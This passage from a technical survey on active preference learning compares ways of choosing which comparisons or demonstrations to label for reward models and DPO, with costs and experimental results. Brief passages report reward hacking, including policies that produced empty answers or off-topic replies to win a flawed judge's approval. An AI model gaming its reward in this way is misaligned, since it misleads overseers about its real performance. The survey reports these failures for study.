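Scheid and colleagues also show that if prompts arrive one at a time and the team must choose a pair from each before seeing the next, an unlucky sequence can keep any method's regret from falling to zero. The team is therefore better off generating a large pool first and choosing from all of it.

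The guarantee describes how quickly regret shrinks as comparisons are added, but its constants are too loose for planning a budget. It applies only when the number of comparisons $T$ is at least $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, that is about 17 million comparisons, or $34 million at $2 each. With 36 features, the minimum is only 1,296, but the guarantee tells us nothing new until about 4 million comparisons, when the upper bound on average regret falls below 2, the most that regret can be under the paper's assumptions. Scheid and colleagues report no experiments that would show how the method performs with fewer comparisons.

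### Using early labels to choose later ones

D-optimal and G-optimal designs reduce uncertainty about every reward gap, including gaps whose sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. Suppose the labels so far put one reward gap between 1 and 5, and another between −0.5 and 1. Although the first interval is wider, only the second pair needs another label, because the first pair's winner is already certain.

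Their greedy method gives each pair a score,

$$D(z)-\big|\hat\eta^\top z\big|,$$

where $\hat\eta$ is the current estimate of the weights and $D(z)$ is half the width of the confidence interval for the reward gap. The score is positive only while the interval includes zero. The method labels the pair with the highest score, updates the estimate and repeats.

Suppose each of $d$ pairs depends on its own feature, and the reward gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A G-optimal method keeps dividing labels almost evenly until the hardest pair is settled, so it needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The greedy method stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

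Zhao and Jun also give a second algorithm, which computes a new design in each round for the pairs that remain unsettled. The main term in its label count is close to the minimum for any method. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it exceeds that minimum by at most a factor of 1.4 if no pair is more one-sided than 90 to 10, and 12.6 if some reach 99 to 1. The full guarantee includes other terms that are impractically large. With 36 features and 2,000 pairs, the initial phase alone would take more than 30 million labels, so their simulations use five labels per feature in that phase instead.

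They tested the greedy method on Anthropic's data, with features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and batches of 50 labels. It predicted held-out preferences better than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well early but improved little later. The greedy method also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, as judged by two larger reward models. However, its lead over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

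Whether a team should use this method depends on what it counts as an error. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair equally, because a reward model has to rank all responses, not just find the best one. Simple regret instead measures the reward lost, which is almost nothing for a mistake on a near-tie. In the 100-feature example, half of the 200 labels go to a pair where a mistake would lose a tenth as much reward as any other mistake. If $\epsilon$ were 0.01, that pair would take about 10,000 labels to prevent a loss that hardly anyone would notice. A team can avoid this by setting a reward gap below which it doesn't care which response ranks higher.

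### Near-ties that people can answer

A pair can look like a near-tie for two reasons. The model may not know what people want, or people may have no preference. Only in the first case is the label worth buying. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, separate the two cases with a measure called information gain:

$$\text{gain}=H(Y)-\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[H(Y\mid\eta)\big].$$

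$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the answer in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the model's prediction of what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty from the person's own indecision, which would remain even if their weights were known.

Their example is a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its owner would like it to merge. Asking about 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour splits the range of possible speeds in half, but no one can feel the difference. The model and the owner are both uncertain about the answer by about one bit, so the information gain is near zero. Asking about 20 or 30 miles an hour can also split the range in half, and most people would have a clear answer, so the gain is close to one bit.

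Bıyık and colleagues prove that an older criterion, which scores a question only by how evenly its answers are predicted to split, gives its highest score to a comparison between two identical options. Choosing language-model comparisons with predicted win rates near 50% carries the same risk, because many of the pairs will be two wordings of the same answer.

Information gain is consistent with the earlier theory. Once the weights are fairly well known, with covariance $\Sigma$, the gain is approximately $\tfrac12p(1-p)\,z^\top\Sigma z$ nats. It is large when people are split, the features differ, and the difference lies in a direction that earlier labels have left uncertain.

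Under the same framework, if a question's cost and the information it provides are measured in the same units, the team should stop when no remaining question is worth more than it costs. This rule is hard to apply to language models because nobody knows how much money a bit of information about the reward is worth. It is still useful for ranking questions, since a long comparison costs more than a short one and should therefore provide more information.

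### Demonstrations in the same units

So far, all the labels have been comparisons. A demonstration can also reveal what people value, because someone who writes a response has passed over all the others. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, model it as a choice among all possible behaviours. For responses to a prompt, the model is

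$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\gamma R(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\gamma R(x,y')\big)}.$$

$\gamma$ describes how reliably the demonstrator finds good responses. The demonstrator chooses at random when $\gamma=0$ and almost always produces the best response when $\gamma$ is large. With only two possible responses and $\gamma=1$, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

The Fisher information of a demonstration follows in the same way as before:

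$$\gamma^2\,\text{Cov}(f),$$

where $\text{Cov}(f)$ is the covariance matrix of the features across the responses that the demonstrator might write. For two responses and $\gamma=1$, this is exactly $p(1-p)zz^\top$. A single comparison informs only one direction in the space of weights, while a demonstration can inform many.

Since both kinds of label add to the same matrix $J$, a team can compare them per dollar. Using the log-determinant of $J$ as the measure of quality, the returns are

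$$\frac{p(1-p)\,z^\top J^{-1}z}{c_C}\quad\text{for a comparison},\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\,\text{tr}\big(J^{-1}\text{Cov}(f)\big)}{c_D}\quad\text{for a demonstration},$$

where $\text{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The team should buy whichever is larger, then update $J$.

These formulas limit how much a demonstration can be worth once the reward is roughly known. The variance of any set of responses is half the average squared distance between two random members, so it can't exceed half the largest squared distance. If people find the two most distant responses equally good, comparing them is worth a quarter of that squared distance. A demonstration is therefore worth at most $2\gamma^2$ such comparisons. If it costs ten times as much as a comparison, $\gamma$ must be at least 2.2 for it to compete. At $\gamma = 2.2$, if a judge picks the better of two responses 73% of the time, a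 writer limited to those two would produce the better one 90% of the time. Meta's Llama 2 team, however, found that people were better at recognizing good answers than at writing them.

At the start of training, demonstrations seem more useful than comparisons. A comparison supplies at most one bit, while a demonstration that reliably picks one of 1,024 clearly different responses can supply ten. The first few demonstrations may therefore be worth ten times as many comparisons, but later ones mostly repeat what the model could already predict.

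These formulas measure only the information a demonstration gives about the reward. In a language-model pipeline, demonstrations also train the policy directly and prevent a cold start, so a team that used the formulas alone would collect too few demonstrations.

### One demonstration and ten comparisons

Palan and colleagues tested the combination in a method called DemPref, which uses demonstrations to narrow down the plausible weights, then chooses comparisons to narrow them further. In three simulated control tasks, they measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. The table shows how many comparisons it took to reach the same accuracy with and without a demonstration.

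| Task | Comparisons alone | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The last column also shows the highest price worth paying for the demonstration, measured in comparisons. If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, it is worth more than it costs in the first two tasks and breaks even in the third.

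Further demonstrations helped less. Three were better than one for landing the spacecraft, but for driving they were better only in the early stages, and for the robot arm they were worse. Palan and colleagues attribute the arm result to poorer demonstrations, since the arm is harder to control. Treating several mediocre demonstrations as reliable evidence makes the model assign high probability to the wrong weights.

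They then asked 15 people to train a physical robot arm with either five demonstrations or one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They chose these amounts because the two had performed about equally well in simulation, where each of the last four demonstrations was therefore worth just under four comparisons. With real people, the mixture worked better. Participants preferred the robot it produced, and some robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the target because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. People also struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, a problem the simulation didn't include.

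When Palan and colleagues kept the demonstration as an option in later comparisons and replaced it whenever the person preferred something else, the model usually learned faster. The benefit was largest when the first demonstration was poor. This refinement may carry over to text. A team could include the written answer among the responses that annotators compare, and immediately see whether the model's answers are now better than the writers'.

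Bıyık and colleagues, who developed DemPref further, also prove that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration has the same content whenever it is collected, but a comparison is more useful if there is already enough information to choose a good question. The argument is conclusive for a single comparison but weaker for a long series, because choosing the best next question at every step doesn't always produce the best series.

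### Learning one reward from both kinds of label

The standard pipeline doesn't use demonstrations to train the reward model, except by starting it from the SFT model. Joint learning fits a single reward to both demonstrations and comparisons. For language models, a simple way to do this is to add the SFT loss to the DPO loss. The derivation of DPO links every reward to the policy that is best for it, so if demonstrators choose responses as that policy would, the policy's SFT loss is also the loss for learning the reward from their demonstrations. The weight on each loss reflects how much the team trusts that source of data.

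Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) developed a fuller version in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*. Their algorithm updates the reward and the policy together. In tests on language models and simulated robots, it did better than existing methods, especially when there was much more of one kind of label than the other. The standard pipeline wastes the most data in that case, because it trains its reward model only on the comparisons, however few there are.

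An earlier experiment shows that the idea doesn't depend on a linear reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used both kinds of feedback to train neural network reward models for nine video games. In seven games, the resulting agents outperformed agents that only imitated the demonstrations, and in two they exceeded human performance. The researchers also saw reward hacking, so learning from both sources doesn't make a reward safe to optimize without limit.

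### Where the assumptions fail

*Fixed features.* Liu, Shi and Sun point out that teams usually train every layer of a reward model, so the features change as the labels arrive. A design that was optimal for the old features may be poor for the new ones. Zhao and Jun froze their language model partly because their theory requires it. A team that trains all the layers can order labels in batches and recompute the features and the design before each batch. It also has to compress thousands of features into a few dozen or a few hundred for the calculations to make sense with the number of labels it can afford, and the compression may remove a quality that people care about.

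An optimal design favours extreme pairs, because they are the most informative if reward is a weighted sum of features, as the preference model assumes. If that assumption is wrong, extreme pairs are the worst ones for detecting the error. Suppose length is one of the features and people prefer answers of medium length. If they compare only the shortest answers with the longest, neither will win consistently, and the fitted model will give length almost no weight. Random pairs would include some medium-length answers and reveal the mistake.

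Disagreement between people causes a similar problem. If half the annotators strongly prefer blunt answers and half strongly prefer gentle ones, the combined labels look like indifference. A method that selects near-ties will keep collecting labels on these pairs, even though more labels won't produce a clear winner. A few repeat labels from the same annotators can distinguish disagreement from indifference, because people with firm preferences will repeat their choices and undecided people won't.

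Demonstrators don't always act as they want a machine to act. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they did themselves. Writers paid a flat fee may likewise keep answers short, and the choice model would treat this as a preference for brevity. A team can check the demonstrations by having other annotators compare them with the language model's answers. If annotators prefer the demonstrations only half the time, $\gamma$ should be low, so that the demonstrations have little weight in the reward model.

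A G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction uncertainty in the pool, even if it concerns a response that the policy would never give. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) instead judge their method by how much true reward the trained policy loses. The method randomly draws several plausible sets of reward weights, trains a policy for each and compares what these policies do. It then uses a D-optimal criterion to choose which comparisons to send to people. In control tasks, the method needed only a small number of questions to come close to the results of training on the true reward.

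Training a policy for every plausible reward would take a lot of compute with a large language model. The guarantee also gets weaker when comparisons can be very one-sided, because it includes the square root of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the agreement rate on the most lopsided comparison possible. This square root roughly triples when agreement rises from 90% to 99%.

Zhao and Jun say the link between a better reward model and a better final policy is an open question. Until someone answers it, the easiest precaution is to fill the pool with the current policy's own answers, so that the team labels only differences the policy might produce. The team should also choose some pairs at random in every batch. Random pairs show how accurate the reward model is on ordinary answers, which deliberately difficult pairs can't do. They also give the team a fair baseline for checking whether the selected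 labels are any better.

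## Whether active selection beats random labelling in practice

Active selection means choosing which items to label by how much a model is likely to learn from their labels, rather than choosing at random. Optimal-design theory gives exact answers only when a reward model's features stay fixed, so researchers who train whole language models mostly use simpler rules. Their results seem to conflict. One method needed less than a tenth of the usual number of labels, but in other trials random selection worked just as well.

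### What the rules pick

Suppose a team has two answers to each of three prompts but only enough budget to label one pair. Five reward models, each trained slightly differently, predict how likely people are to prefer the first answer in each pair.

| Pair | Predictions of the five models | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50% | 0.08 |
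| C | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 |

A group of models like this is called an ensemble, and the ensemble-disagreement rule picks pair B, where the predictions vary most. All five models fit the existing labels, so if they still disagree about a pair, those labels don't determine the answer and a new label should help. Information gain is also highest for pair B, at 0.26 bits compared with zero for the others.

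A team with only one reward model can use uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair where the model's predicted chance that one response is preferred to the other is closest to 50%. This rule can't distinguish A from B.

In DPO, the predicted margin is the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers. A small-margin rule picks pairs where this gap is small, such as A or B, while a large-margin rule picks pairs like C. The argument for the large-margin rule is that a confident prediction needs the most correction when it is wrong, though it seems odd to label pairs where the model already predicts a clear winner.

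The entropy rule chooses prompts instead of pairs. The team samples $N$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to each prompt $x$ and computes

$$H(x)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x).$$

The score is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers. But the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the score also rises with length. A prompt with 300-token answers and an average log-probability of −0.5 per token scores 150, while one with 30-token answers and an average of −1 scores 30, even though the model is less sure of each token. Without a correction for length, the rule can select mostly prompts with long answers, which take annotators the most time to read.

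All these rules score prompts one at a time, so they may select fifty near-copies of the same difficult prompt. A variety rule prevents this by favouring prompts unlike those already chosen.

### Disagreement and variety on human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active selection on Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of human choices between Reddit summaries. They hid the labels and trained a 417-million-parameter reward model. At each step they drew 16 pairs at random, used a rule to pick one and revealed its label, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

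One study compared random choice with uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and Thompson sampling, which follows one randomly chosen member of the ensemble at each step. None of the three did significantly better than random choice after 1,024 or 4,096 labels.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the true preferences, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too alike, because all started from the same pretrained model and differed at first only in the random weights of their last layers. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where the networks started from scratch,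 ensembles had helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

The experiment rules out a dramatic reduction in the number of labels needed, but it could easily have missed a moderate one that would still be worthwhile. On the same kind of data, doubling the labels had raised accuracy by only about 1.1 points, so a selection rule that halved the number of labels needed would raise accuracy by about one point. Even when trained on all of the roughly 93,000 labels, this reward model reached only 61.8% accuracy, with a margin of error of 3 points across five runs, which is large enough to hide a one-point gain.

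Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit on the same Reddit data. Disagreement alone was again no better than random choice, because it kept selecting redundant examples. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a variety term that spreads the chosen prompts across the language model's feature space. It needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer when tested on a different kind of text. They measured only the preference model's predictions and didn't train a policy with it, so the saving could be smaller when measured on a trained policy. Still, the two experiments are compatible and together suggest that a team should add a variety term before training a larger ensemble.

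### Random pairs in online DPO

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applied selection directly to the policy. In each round, the researchers drew a large batch of prompts, kept those with the highest entropy, generated two answers to each and selected the pairs with the largest DPO margins. GPT-4 labelled these pairs, and they retrained the original model on all the labels so far. With models of about 1 billion parameters, this approach raised win rates by 1–6% on average on summarization and a sentiment task. Because scores rise slowly with more data, achieving even this gain without active selection could take many more labels.

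*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with three rules, based on entropy, on preference certainty (Muldrew and colleagues' measure of the margin), and on both. One model started at 23.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. After four rounds of labelling, it reached 34.6% with random pairs, 36.6% with entropy, 37.3% with preference certainty and 39.4% with both. Preference certainty alone needed only three rounds to match the final random result, a saving of a quarter. On competition mathematics, however, none of the three rules beat random selection in the first round. The model started at only 4.6% there, so most pairs probably consisted of two wrong answers, and no selection rule can gain much from those.

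The combination of entropy and large margins did less well in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where it gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection. The paper tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers throughout training and learns from their labels right away. Each setting used 10,000 prompts, with reward models or GPT-5 models in place of human annotators.

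The table shows their results for harmlessness. The win rate compares the trained policy with the SFT model it started from, and the last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, in percentage points. DeBERTa is an older, weaker reward model, and Beaver was built for safety. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Source of labels | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, selected |
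|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

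With GPT-5-mini, the best judge in the table, random labels gave the higher win rate for all three policies. With the other two judges, random labelling sometimes destroyed the model's general abilities, and selection mostly prevented this. Chance could explain any one of these cases. The Gemma-2B result with Beaver has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which is about what one collapsed run in three would produce. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapse, three selected runs would all avoid it 30% of the time. But random labelling lost more than 9 points in three of the settings, and at the same collapse rate, the chance that all nine selected runs there would avoid collapse is under 3%, so selection probably does protect against it.

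Selection may protect a model by changing it less. When DPO already ranks a pair correctly by a large margin, the label has almost no effect on the policy. Training on many such pairs would limit both the damage from a bad judge and the benefit from a good one, which fits most of the results in the table. If so, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping should give similar protection at no cost, though Oh and colleagues didn't test this.

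### Judge scores can rise while the model fails

Win rates can also be misleading when a model collapses. In one run of Gemma-2B trained with Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%. An empty answer can't be harmful, so a safety judge may well rate it above a clumsy one.

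DeBERTa rewarded a different failure. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa responded with a remark about a presidential election. The affected policies had over-optimized a flawed score, and some of them beat the SFT model more than 90% of the time according to the same judge used to train them.

Comparisons of selection rules are particularly exposed to this problem, because a rule that makes the policy exploit the judge faster will seem to need fewer labels. Evaluating the final models with a different judge, or preferably with people, makes this error less likely. Oh and colleagues also used general benchmarks, which caught the worst collapses. But the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests scored from the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, so they could miss a model that has stopped writing useful answers. Someone should also read a few dozen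 answers from each version and track their average length.

### Where a tenfold saving comes from

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest saving. Working at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they matched the result of ordinary RLHF on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. At $2 a label, that would cut the bill from $400,000 to under $40,000. They compared four versions of RLHF, all with a reward model:

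| Version | Who writes the answers | Which two answers get a label | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | A random pair | After all the labels have arrived |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | A random pair | Every 25,600 labels, by retraining from the start |
| Online | The current policy | A random two of 16 answers | After every 64 labels |
| Exploring | The current policy | The two of 16 on which an ensemble disagrees most | After every 64 labels |

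The tenfold figure comes from comparing the exploring version with the offline one, which differ in several ways. Only the gap between the online and exploring versions measures the benefit of choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and exploration with large gains, but they don't say how much of the tenfold saving comes from each.

The gap between the offline and online versions also reflects differences other than on-policy labelling. The online version trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline version uses random pairs. It also takes extra training steps on new, unlabelled answers and adds a small positive constant to every reward signal. Without this constant, performance rose for a while and then crashed. A team that buys all its labels at once could adopt some of these changes, which might close part of the gap.

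The periodic version is the closest to how companies buy labels, but it can't show what a few rounds would do for a small budget, because it is identical to the offline version until its first retraining at 25,600 labels. By then, the exploring version has already achieved its tenfold saving.

Ensemble disagreement worked here even though it had failed for Gleave and Irving, perhaps because of how the ensemble stays varied. Asghari and colleagues put 100 small networks on top of one shared language model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each network includes a random part that training never changes, so the networks keep disagreeing about answers unlike any labelled so far. In one example, the rule passed over "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" and selected "positive" and "Neutral", a pair whose label would be informative.

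The annotator was simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It sampled its preferences from the same Bradley–Terry model that the method assumes. The same simulator then judged the final policies. Real annotators get tired, disagree with each other and misread long answers, so a team shouldn't expect the full tenfold saving from human labels.

The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each version's win rate after $n$ labels with

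$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that describe how quickly that version learns. Setting two such curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to

$$n^{\,b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1}.$$

The saving can grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if $b_{\text{explore}}$ is about 2.2 times $b_{\text{offline}}$. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, so a modest error in the fitted curves would greatly change the forecast. The comparison also requires extending the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment's 200,000 training prompts could supply. The formula assumes that offline training would eventually win every comparison, but reward hacking usually stops the improvement long before that. Only the tenfold saving is suitable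 for planning a budget, because it was measured, although with a simulated annotator.

### Close pairs or clear ones

Muldrew and colleagues justify large margins by the way DPO learns. The gradient gives each pair a weight of

$$\sigma\big(\text{reward of the loser}-\text{reward of the winner}\big),$$

using the model's implicit rewards. With a margin of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the model had the order wrong and 0.05 if it had it right. A tie always gets 0.5. Let $s=\sigma(\text{margin})$, and let $q$ be the chance that the model has the order right. The average weight is then

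$$q(1-s)+(1-q)s.$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if $q$ is below 0.5. Large margins therefore produce a larger average weight only when the model's confident predictions are wrong more often than right. That is most plausible very early in training, which is the stage Muldrew and colleagues have in mind. The size of an update depends on how much the two answers differ as well as on the weight.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that small margins work better. The experiments started from a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SFT and DPO on 10,000 examples. The model generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt, and the reward model PairRM acted as the annotator. Choosing the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt beat choosing a random pair, which in turn beat choosing the pair with the largest margin.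 The order was the same when selecting among prompts instead of among answers.

Large-margin labels could even do harm. In one comparison, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the 15,000 with the smallest produced a worse policy. Yang and colleagues also found that the model's predictions were right 61–63% of the time when they selected for large margins and 54–55% of the time when they selected for small ones. At 62% accuracy and a margin of 3, the average weight from the formula above is 0.39, compared with 0.5 for a tie.

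In open-ended writing, people may have no clear preference between two answers that the model scores similarly. Such pairs take longer to judge, and annotators agree on them less often. Yang and colleagues assume that every pair costs the same to label, which favours their rule.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) supports the opposite choice. The researchers collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models in 12 families. An ensemble predicted each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. A rule then picked one pair of answers per prompt, and a large language model labelled the pair. The researchers used the same pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model, in percentage points.

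| How the rule chooses a pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model's answer against a tiny one's (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

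Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB, the two rules that select pairs with a large predicted gap, produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. The claim of one sixth of the data comes from this result. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset.

This advantage doesn't appear on every benchmark. DeltaUCB's average lead over random choice is 7.4 points, and about 70% of it comes from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares whole answers. On instruction following, which a program checks, DeltaUCB gained 2.5 points and random choice gained 2.8.

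The last row of the table complicates the claim further. DeltaQwen uses no labels. It treats the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it produced the best average result for DPO. Since nobody judged the pairs, most of the benefit must therefore come from their content. A clear contrast between a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer teaches the policy much as a demonstration does. A team that can get such pairs for the price of running two models has little reason to pay people to label them.

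The two groups disagree partly because they measure different margins. Yang and colleagues use the policy's own implicit reward, so a large margin means the policy has already learned to prefer one answer. Melikidze and colleagues use a margin predicted by a separate model. Their policy is identical to its reference model when DPO begins, so its own margin is zero for every pair, and every label initially has the same weight. A large predicted margin at that stage suggests a better answer that the policy has yet to learn from.

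Whether a large margin reflects a real difference in quality also depends on where the answers come from. It usually does among answers from 30 models, but eight answers from one policy may differ little in quality, so a large margin among them is often a mistake or the result of a quirk of style.

Reward models and directly trained policies benefit from somewhat different pairs, but this explains less of the dispute. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons was worse than random selection for DPO and slightly better for the reward model, although the second difference is too small to be reliable. DeltaQwen pairs were the best for DPO and by far the worst for the reward model, probably because they always contrast the same two models. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that a reward model benefits more from variety than from a large gap between responses. But DeltaUCB worked well for both,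 and Yang and colleagues got good results from small margins while training a policy directly, so the purpose of the labels doesn't determine which rule to use.

When both answers in a pair come from the current policy, Yang and colleagues' results support labelling the pairs that the model rates as close, as long as people can still choose between the answers. Pairs with large predicted gaps are useful mainly when the pool includes answers from much stronger and weaker models.

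### One batch or several rounds

Any selection rule that relies on a model's predictions needs some labels before it can work. In DPO, all the margins are zero until training begins, so they can't distinguish between pairs. For separate reward models, Gao and colleagues found that training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave results barely better than guessing, and predictions that poor can't identify informative pairs. The first 2,000 or so pairs should therefore be chosen at random, except for any rule that ensures variety, since such a rule doesn't depend on labels.

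The number of labelling rounds affects both label quality and project cost. More rounds keep the answers closer to the current policy and let the selection rule use more recent predictions. But each round requires a new training run, a new set of answers and annotators who are ready to start when the answers arrive.

The DeepMind method is an extreme case because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds. If annotators returned one batch each working day, the project would take over a year. If 64 people worked at the same time and each comparison took five minutes, the labelling would take about 26 hours, plus training time between batches. A company with a permanent pool of annotators could arrange this, unlike a team that orders weekly deliveries from a vendor.

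Yang and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs in each of three rounds. The policy trained on small-margin pairs improved every round, while the policy trained on random pairs improved at first but got worse by the end. Using all the prompts in a single round also did worse than three rounds of small-margin selection. These results support combining selection with fresh answers, at least for DPO.

The team then tested how to divide 30,000 prompts among the three rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final win rate was 13.5% when the rounds shrank from 15,000 prompts to 10,000 and then 5,000. Equal rounds gave 13.1%, and growing rounds gave 12.1%. With PairRM as the judge, equal rounds did slightly better, at 19.6%, compared with 19.4% for shrinking rounds and 19.1% for growing ones. Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the prompts in the early rounds, because a better early policy generates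 better answers for the later rounds.

Their reasoning makes sense, but the differences are tiny. The test has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 13% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Labels bought early also go out of date as the policy improves, perhaps more so in a longer project. The safest conclusion is that a team shouldn't save most of its budget for the last round. It might split about 9,500 labels over four rounds as 3,500, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,500, and move money to later rounds if the reward model's accuracy drops on new answers.

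### When selection is worth its cost

Oh and colleagues argue that selection is too slow to justify, since each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9, or 20.2 times as long. This objection depends on the price of a label. At $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. If a cycle produces 64 labels at $2 each, the labels cost $128 and the extra computing is negligible. At the GPT-4o price of $0.0011 per label, the same 64 labels cost 7 cents, about half as much as the extra computing.

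Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimate uncertainty without training an ensemble. Their method tracks uncertainty in a few directions in which the reward model's parameters can vary, then generates as many plausible reward models as the selection rule needs. It ran much faster than ensembles and learned from labels at least as efficiently, but these results come only from simulated control tasks.

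For human labels, the larger costs are engineering time, delays between rounds and the difficulty of the selected pairs. Suppose random labelling would take $n$ labels at a price of $c$ each. Selection reduces the number by a fraction $s$, but each selected label costs a fraction $h$ more because the pairs are harder to judge. If building and running the system costs $K$, the net saving is

$$n\,c\,\big[1-(1-s)(1+h)\big]-K.$$

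Melo and colleagues measured a one-third saving in labels from active selection. If selected pairs cost 20% more to label, that saves $4,000 on an order of 10,000 labels at $2 each, before the cost of the selection system. An engineer could easily charge more than that to build it. If the pairs cost 50% more, selection saves nothing. With expert labels at $50 each, the same order saves $100,000 at the 20% premium, so selection is clearly worth trying.

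How much active selection helps depends as much on the pool of prompts as on the price. It helps most when the pool contains many near-duplicates or a few rare topics that random choice would miss. It helps little when every prompt is distinct and the policy's own answers vary widely, which is how Oh and colleagues explain their result. In that case, labelling random pairs of the current policy's answers captures much of the benefit without a selection system.

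A team that already owns labelled pairs can test a selection rule without buying new ones, as Gleave and Irving did. The team hides the labels, uses the rule to choose 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 of them to reveal, and compares the resulting reward models with ones trained on random sets of the same sizes. Each comparison needs several runs, because even a rule that halves the number of labels needed may raise accuracy by only one point. The test can understate the benefit, since the rule can only choose among existing pairs. If the rule clearly does better, the team can use it for most of the next order and keep some random pairs as a check. If it doesn't, the engineers' time is probably better spent on getting newer answers and a more varied set of prompts.

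## Choosing prompts for policy optimization

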